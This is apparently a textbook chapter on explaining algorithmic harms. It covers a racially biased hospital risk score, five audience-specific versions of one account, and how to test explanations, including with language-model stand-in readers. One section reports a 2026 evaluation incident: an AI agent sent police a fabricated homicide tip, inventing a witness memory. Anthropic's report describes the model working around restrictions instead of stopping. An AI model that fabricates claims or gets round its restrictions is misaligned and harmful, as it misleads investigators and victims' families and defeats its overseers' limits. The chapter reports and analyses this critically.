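Many US health systems use risk scores to choose which patients with complex needs get dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. Unusually, they had the model's inputs and outputs, the label it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients. Their main sample was insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were white. The figures describe the tool as it was then.

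The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked their doctors to consider enrolling them if they scored above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The researchers simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

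The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. The developer deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which introduced measurement bias because Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less than white patients with as many chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

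There was some reason to predict cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools by how well they predicted costs. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels, then looked at the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predictions from each model.

| What the model predicted | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
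|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from predicting cost to predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, which then accounted for a somewhat smaller part of total spending.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested changing only the label, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With this change, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working on a better label for a future version,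 and the researchers took no payment.

Obermeyer and colleagues did not test any explanation techniques, but their results make it fairly clear how these would have performed. An attribution for the patient who couldn't get to the clinic would probably have correctly listed her low past costs. A counterfactual might have been "if your care had cost 6,000 dollars more last year, you would have got a place", which would be useless to her and mildly insulting. The patients most similar to her would also have had low costs, some for the same reason.

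Error rates by group would have been the most misleading, because they look like a test for discrimination. The score was fair when measured against its label, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A gap between the groups appeared only when the researchers compared the score with illness. A data history would have pointed towards the fault if somebody had recorded what the label was and why the developer chose it.

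### Five versions of one account

Suppose a hospital that used this score wrote its explanations in November 2019, a few weeks after the study appeared. The patient is again the Black woman with diabetes and heart disease. Her score, at the 80th percentile, was too low for automatic enrolment but high enough to prompt her doctor to consider her, and the doctor did not put her forward. The patient and the hospital's promises are invented, but the statistics are from the study.

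The **patient** wants a place in the programme and wants to know whether the hospital treated her unfairly. She knows why her bills were low but nothing about labels.

> Last year we did not offer you a place in our extra-care programme. The way we chose patients may have been unfair to you. We used a computer score to find the people who most needed support. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and we treated that as a measure of need. On average, care for Black patients costs less than care for equally ill white patients, probably because Black patients have a harder time getting care. So the score made many Black patients look healthier than they were. You told us that you missed appointments because you couldn't get to the clinic, and that kept your costs low too. The company that made the score chose to predict cost, and we chose to use it. Your doctor saw your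 score and did not recommend you for the programme. We do not know yet whether you should have had a place. A nurse will review your health records by 13 December without using the score. The company has tested a better version, but we don't have it yet. You don't have to do anything for the review. If you want to add information or ask for a different doctor, you can call Ruth Osei in Patient Services. If you feel worse, please see a doctor now.

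The letter leaves out the rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent because she could mistake it for her own chance of a place. It also omits the list of inputs, since she did nothing wrong that she could correct. The letter should mention race, although some managers would prefer to leave it out to avoid upsetting her. Without it, she would think that missed appointments were the full explanation and would have no reason to suspect discrimination. Suresh and colleagues observe that patients may also want to explain medical decisions to their families, which is another reason to avoid technical terms.

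Her **physician** has to decide what to do about her and about other patients with similar scores.

> The risk score predicts next year's costs, so a low score doesn't mean that a patient is well. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. I have attached a list of your patients who have four or more active conditions and are not in the programme. By 6 December, please check their recent blood-sugar and blood-pressure results, emergency visits and missed appointments. You can refer anyone who would benefit, whatever their score. Dr Lind can answer questions about the score.

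The physician's memo omits the experiments with other labels because they would not change how the physician treats anyone. It includes a list of patients because a general reminder to use clinical judgement might achieve little. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those the hospital enrolled. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 per cent. The hospital's doctors didn't know about the fault, so a warning might have helped them, but a list is safer. The memo also doesn't suggest adding points for Black patients, because an average gap of one condition is a poor guide to any individual's health.

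The **hospital buyer**, who manages the contract, has to decide whether to keep the tool.

> We have been using the score to find the patients who need most support, but it underestimates the needs of Black patients. It predicts cost, as its maker intended, and patients with the same score go on to cost about the same, whatever their race. In the study, a model that predicted chronic conditions put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group, and that group's share of all costs was 12.1 per cent instead of 16.5. Before we renew, we need to decide whether this programme is mainly for saving money or for treating illness. If it is for treating illness, we should ask for a score that predicts something other than cost, and for results by race on our own patients. Until then, nobody should use a low score to turn a patient away.

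The buyer doesn't need patients' names or clinical guidance. The buyer's version includes the hospital's own part in the harm, even though this is uncomfortable, because blaming only the supplier could lead the buyer to replace this score with another that also predicts cost.

The **developer** needs enough detail to reproduce the fault and repair it:

- The label was total spending in the following year. At equal scores, costs were similar for both groups but active chronic conditions were not. To reproduce the result, compare the number of conditions by race at each score.
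- The inputs already exclude race, so removing it is not a remedy. More records with the same label would have the same fault.
- An index of health and cost reduced the excess in the national data from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. The remaining gap still needs an explanation.
- Hospitals use the score to judge need, and ours prompts doctors above the 55th percentile. A new version needs testing at that level as well as at the 97th.
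- At least one patient had low costs because she couldn't get to the clinic. Please check whether missed appointments identify other patients whose needs the score underestimates.

This version leaves out her name, which the developer does not need, and the practical advice to patients. It keeps her reason for missing appointments, because the claims data record only the care people received.

The **regulator** wants to know how many people the score affected, whether anyone broke the law and whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, and asked the company to stop using it unless the company could show that the tool did not discriminate.

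> We used a score that predicted costs to decide which patients to enrol or refer. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The supplier has found the same pattern in national data. We enclose the contract, our cut-offs and who approved them, each version of the score, and enrolment figures by race for each year we used it. We do not yet know how many patients missed a place because of the score. The published estimate, that the Black share of automatic enrolments would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent if this disparity were removed, comes from a simulation at one hospital. We are reviewing individual records and will report the number by 31 January. We have stopped using low scores to exclude patients, but we do not yet have a corrected score. Other tools that predict costs may have the same fault.

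The regulator's version omits the least. It leaves out advice for doctors and the names of patients, which the regulator can request if it has the power to see them. The hospital might want to include an industry estimate, cited by Obermeyer and colleagues, that tools of this kind assess roughly 200 million Americans a year. The estimate would help explain why other hospitals need checking, but it doesn't measure how many people this tool harmed.

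All five versions identify the same fault, and none describes the score as repaired.

### A false murder tip

A case from 2026 shows how an account of a model's behaviour can leave a different audience dissatisfied. On 18 July, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had instructed the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but not to submit forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, but the page had no description of the killer.

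Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups this and other cases by what Claude did, such as submitting a sensitive form or getting round a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Other developers and safety researchers would want to know these details.

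Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. But the police stressed that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and according to Bot Mutiny they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another 9 to report it.

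These two delays need separate explanations. Better monitoring is a sensible remedy for the first but would not shorten the second, which depended on what people at Anthropic did once they knew. They may have had good reasons for that delay, such as checking for other cases before contacting anyone, and the police would need to hear those reasons.

Anthropic's general account of the causes is also of limited use to the police. It described most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This does not fit the tip very well, since the instructions did not rule out forms. A more specific explanation would be that the company ran a model on real websites with a gap in its instructions, and that the model invented a witness's memory to complete a form. "Minimal impact" also needs qualifying, because the tip was kept from investigators by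 spam filtering that Anthropic did not control.

The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable in a public report, especially where a model had exploited a software flaw. The police needed the details and could get them in private. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip. The murder victim's relatives would mainly need to know that no detective had acted on the tip, and whom they could ask about it. They would not need the technical account or the list of other incidents.

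## Checking whether the explanation works

The hospital's letter to the patient is accurate and uses plain words, but a patient might still misunderstand it. She might think she has to phone somebody before the nurse will review her records, or conclude that she caused the problem by missing appointments. To find out, the hospital has to give the letter to readers and see what they do.

### From no readers to real ones

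Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and involves no people. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, and in *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended audience does its real task. Researchers have since tried a fourth level, in which language models stand in for the readers.

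| Level | Test of a loan refusal letter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No readers | A program measures the reading level and compares the stated reasons with the model's output | Easy sentences can still mislead |
| Stand-in readers | A language model plays the applicant and chooses a next step | Models don't react as people do |
| Simplified task | Volunteers read an invented applicant's letter and choose a next step | They have nothing to lose |
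| Real task | The lender counts how many applicants with an error in their file get it corrected | It is slow, and a bad draft could cost somebody a loan |

Simplified tasks include choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a system's output, and working out what would have to change to alter the output. For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people. If a loan officer's two-line note helps applicants as much as the output of explanation software, the lender doesn't need the software. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people most suitable when earlier experiments with people have validated the formula used to score explanations. Such tests may also suit methods that are still immature, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

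One popular formula measures *correctness*, or how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher correctness helps people. They showed 200 participants curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, and highlighted the part of each curve that supposedly decided its class. Depending on the participant's group, the highlighting overlapped with the part that actually decided the class by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more curves.

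Participants were right 69 per cent of the time when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5 per cent when it was 85 per cent correct, 54 per cent at 70 and 52.5 per cent at 55. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A developer who raised correctness from 55 to 70 per cent would have reported progress, but the change would have made no meaningful difference to users. Even with fully correct highlighting, 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 right. The task was deliberately abstract, so these figures don't show how correct a loan letter has to be.

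### When a language model plays the reader

A stand-in reader can be useful without behaving exactly like a person. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, point out that it will rank two explanations correctly if its errors on them differ by less than the gap between people's results. Suppose 60 per cent of people act correctly after letter A and 50 per cent after letter B, while a language model's rates are 85 and 80 per cent. The model's errors of 25 and 30 points differ by only 5, less than the 10-point gap between the human rates, so it still ranks A first. If the human rates were 60 and 57 per cent and the errors stayed the same, the model's rates would be 85 and 87 per cent, and it would rank B first, which is wrong. Stand-ins are therefore least reliable for comparing two similar drafts, which is often what an organisation needs to do.

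Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models adapted versions of five studies that other researchers had run with people. In one of these studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used different explanations to improve a model. Twelve of the language models ranked the explanations broadly in line with the human results, but only five did so reliably.

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, got worse results. They used LLMs as stand-ins to try to reproduce how often people had relied on an AI's unfinished answer instead of looking it up. The best stand-in missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It also misjudged the differences between subjects, such as law and mathematics, by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. They tested only older open models, but stand-in readers still seem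 to have the same limits as simulated survey respondents, so human readers should test the final version of an explanation.

### When the task changes, so does the winner

Tests with people can mislead too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with an actual decision, using the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. It explained its answer by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

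In the simplified task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw recommendations with a different kind of explanation in each half of the session.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
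| Trust with similar plates, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredient lists, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

The simplified task would have led a designer to expect people to prefer the similar plates, and it showed no difference in performance. When people made the decision themselves, they preferred the ingredient lists but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results differed because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

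The researchers also asked 11 people to make the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. An organisation testing a letter should therefore let people read it on their own before asking them questions.

Even the "actual" task had no consequences for the online workers who did it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* warns that people with no stake in a task put in less effort, so they don't behave as the real audience would. It adds that the studies with the most consistent findings typically used tasks close to participants' own work.

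Explanations can still improve decisions. In the food experiment, people were right 74 per cent of the time with explanations, 68 per cent with recommendations alone and 46 per cent without help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) likewise measures an explanation's value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. It reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped.

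### What to measure

The right measure depends on what the reader wants to do.

| Purpose | Test | Success | Also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Readers get a letter and a file with one real error | They name the error and ask the right office to correct it | Readers who contest a sound decision |
| Use a system | Professionals judge cases in which some outputs are wrong | They reject the wrong outputs | Correct outputs they reject |
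| Repair a system | Engineers get a system with a known fault | They identify the stage where the fault entered | Time taken, and repairs that miss the fault |
| Get a better result next time | Refused applicants get advice | They follow it and get the loan | What it cost them |

The last column matters because an explanation can pass half the test by pushing everyone in one direction. For example, a letter that urged every reader to appeal would lead many people to appeal, both with and without good grounds.

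Kenny and colleagues score advice by its average benefit to everyone who receives it, counting zero for anyone who doesn't follow it. If 80 per cent of applicants follow a lender's advice and a quarter of those then get a loan, the advice has helped 20 per cent of applicants. Harder advice that only 40 per cent follow, but that works for 70 per cent of them, helps 28 per cent. The formula can also include the lender's gain from the loan, but after a harm the lender should report that gain separately. Kenny and colleagues cover five purposes of explanation, including improving a model and relying on it appropriately, but not contesting a decision.

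They measure repair by how much better the model performs afterwards, which could miss a faulty label like the hospital's. It is safer to ask engineers where they think the fault is before they change anything.

### Why satisfaction and trust are poor substitutes

Readers who call an explanation clear may be responding to its tone, and they can't judge what it leaves out. Many organisations still prefer to ask readers whether an explanation is clear, because this takes only one question.

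Baer and colleagues found that 37 per cent of participants shown the least correct highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Across the whole experiment, participants' ratings were only weakly correlated with their performance (at most 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was somewhat stronger when the explanations were fully correct and mostly near zero when they were faulty.

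Trust is an even worse measure after a harm, because a good explanation of the harm should often reduce trust. An organisation that treats rising trust as success would have a reason to rewrite a good letter so that it no longer explained the harm.

Asking readers whether they are satisfied is still useful. People may not finish a letter that insults them, and a low rating can reveal this when a count of correct actions can't.

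### A test with two groups of 50

Suppose the lender wants to replace its refusal letter with a warmer one. It recruits 100 renters and randomly gives 50 the old letter and 50 the new one. Each renter also gets the file of an invented applicant. The file lists a job change that never happened, and the lender would have approved the loan without it. The renters can find the error by comparing the letter with the applicant's employment record. The lender asks them what they would do next, then how satisfied they are. All the figures are invented.

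| | Old letter | New letter |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the explanation | 24 of 50 (48%) | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Would ask for the false job change to be corrected | 17 (34%) | 18 (36%) |
| Would take some other step | 24 (48%) | 12 (24%) |
| Would do nothing | 9 (18%) | 20 (40%) |

Satisfaction rose by 28 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 to 46 points, so people probably like the new letter better. Correct action rose by only 2 points, with an interval from a loss of about 17 to a gain of about 21. The lender can't claim that the new letter helps people act, but it also hasn't proved that the letters are equally good. It would need about 370 readers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point improvement.

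The test is still large enough to check the letters against a fixed target. If the lender requires eight in ten readers to take the right step, both letters clearly fail, because even the top of the interval for the new letter is about 49 per cent.

The most worrying result is in the bottom row, where the share of readers who would do nothing rose by 22 percentage points, with an interval from about 5 to 39. The warmer letter seems to have made more people accept a wrong decision, but a lender that asked only about satisfaction would have adopted it.

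Before testing another draft, the lender should ask the readers who did nothing why they stopped. It should also add a second file with no error, to check that the next letter doesn't lead people to contest sound decisions. If a later draft does well, the lender could try it on real applicants, as long as every version contains what the law requires. Staff should also check the files of people who don't respond, so that nobody loses a loan because of the test.

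### Over-reliance, overload and false reassurance

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A sign of it is that people are much less accurate when the system is wrong than when it is right. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent with ingredient lists, but only from 78 to 63 per cent with similar plates. An overall average would have hidden this difference. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates, as in the prediction task, people were right about 73 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists and 74 per cent with the similar plates.

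A police force that wanted to test its officers would need to include false matches like Maria's among the photographs, because otherwise an officer who approves every match would do well. It should also count the correct matches that officers reject, because an explanation that makes them suspicious of every match isn't useful.

*Overload* happens when an explanation requires more attention than readers can give it. They may take a long time and still miss the next step, or answer questions about the opening paragraph but not the last one. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment described the highlighting but not the curve underneath. A simple check is to cut the explanation by half and test it again. If more readers then act correctly, the original explanation was too long.

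Overload can also lead to over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists tiring to check, so they accepted the AI's answer instead.

The most serious failure is an explanation that makes an unfair system look fair. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A lender could produce the same effect without saying anything false by mentioning income and debt but leaving out renting.

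Testers can check an explanation format by using it to describe two systems, one of which they know to be unfair. Readers should rate the unfair system lower and be able to say what is wrong with it. If they rate both the same, the format is obscuring what they need to know.

### Explanations that language models write or adapt

Language models make it easy to write a separate explanation for each reader, and people tend to like the results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from explanation software, with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

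The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the charts better. Their instructions also told the model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. One text, for example, credited a chart with raising factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That number could have made readers more trusting without helping them learn to read the chart.

Obaidi and colleagues found a similar preference in *Writing Better Software Explanations*. Their 17 survey participants were more satisfied with replies that practitioners wrote with a language model's help than with those practitioners wrote alone. People controlled the facts in that study. The paper also cites research on programming questions in which users sometimes preferred a language model's well-written answers to better ones, even though the model's often contained errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns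 that when the stakes are high, a fluent explanation that misrepresents a model may mislead people more than no explanation would.

Adapting a text can introduce errors. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite fact-checks for readers of different ages, education and habits. Depending on the model, 74 to 99 per cent of the rewrites kept the verdict, made only supported claims and didn't overstate the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites failed this check 17 per cent of the time, yet simulated readers preferred them to the originals in 83 to 86 per cent of comparisons. Language models judged both the accuracy and the preferences, so human judges might produce different figures.

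Omissions are harder to notice because every remaining sentence may be true. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six language models four questions about quitting smoking, each time as one of 12 imaginary people. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22 per cent of its answers to teenagers and 88 per cent of its answers to 40-year-olds. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since US guidance doesn't recommend these medicines for minors. But that guidance doesn't explain why five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave experts an average of 2.7 of seven basic facts and gave novices 4.2. The imaginary people also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the only reason.

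Yousefi and colleagues then told the models to meet a *factual floor*, a set of facts that every user should get when relevant, but let them vary the wording. In all six models, the gaps between age groups in how often the model named prescription medicines fell to 10 points or less. But one model, Grok 4.3, shortened its answers by about half and mentioned health risks less often than before, although the instructions required it to include them. An organisation therefore can't assume instructions that work with one model will work with another.

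Checking drafts against the source can prevent many omissions. In *PONTE*, Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn software output about diabetes and loan risks into text for patients, clinicians, applicants or bank officers. An automatic check sent a draft back if it had a wrong number or left out one of the changes that would have altered the result. With one model, this process raised the share of complete diabetes explanations from 80 to 99 per cent. The check compares the text only with the software's output, so it could not have revealed that the hospital's score predicted the wrong thing. The 17 people who rated the texts were playing roles, and none had to act on what they read.

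An explanation adapted for a particular kind of reader may not suit that reader. In one study in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), only about half of the responses correctly identified the kind of reader a text was for, although the adapted texts tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding.

### Checking that every version agrees

Several versions of one explanation can contradict each other whether people or language models write them. Someone who didn't write any of them can check them as follows:

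1. List the facts that identify the source of the harm, who was responsible, what has changed and what nobody knows yet. Use the full account for this, not one of the versions.
2. For each version, mark each fact as stated, left out on purpose, missing or contradicted.
3. Compare numbers, dates and degrees of certainty. "May have" in one version and "did" in another is a contradiction unless the evidence changed in between.
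4. Give the versions to different readers and ask them all the same questions, such as what the score measured, who chose it and whether the hospital has repaired it.
5. Correct the full account first if it is wrong, then every version that depends on it.

Here is part of the second step for the five invented hospital versions:

| Fact | Patient | Physician | Buyer | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
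| The score predicted cost | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| The hospital used it to judge need | Stated | Missing | Stated | Stated | Stated, as enrolment and referral |
| At equal scores, Black patients were sicker | Stated | Stated | Stated | Direction missing | Stated |
| Low scores no longer exclude anyone | Left out | Stated, for referrals | An instruction | Left out | A finished change |

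Half a sentence each would fill the gaps in the physician's and developer's versions. The gap in the last row is more serious because the hospital says in the regulator's version that it has stopped using low scores to exclude patients, but in the buyer's version it only instructs staff not to. Before sending either version, someone has to find out whether staff have excluded anyone because of a low score since the instruction.

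Two versions of the explanation conflict only if they give different answers to the same question. For example, the physician has until 6 December to check her patients, and the nurse has until 13 December to review one patient's records. Both dates can be right because they are deadlines for different tasks.

The fourth step can reveal conflicts that comparing sentences would miss. If people who read the patient's letter blame the company and people who read the regulator's version blame the hospital, the two versions have left readers with incompatible beliefs, even if every sentence is true. The hospital will also have to repeat the check in January, when it learns how many patients missed a place because of the score.
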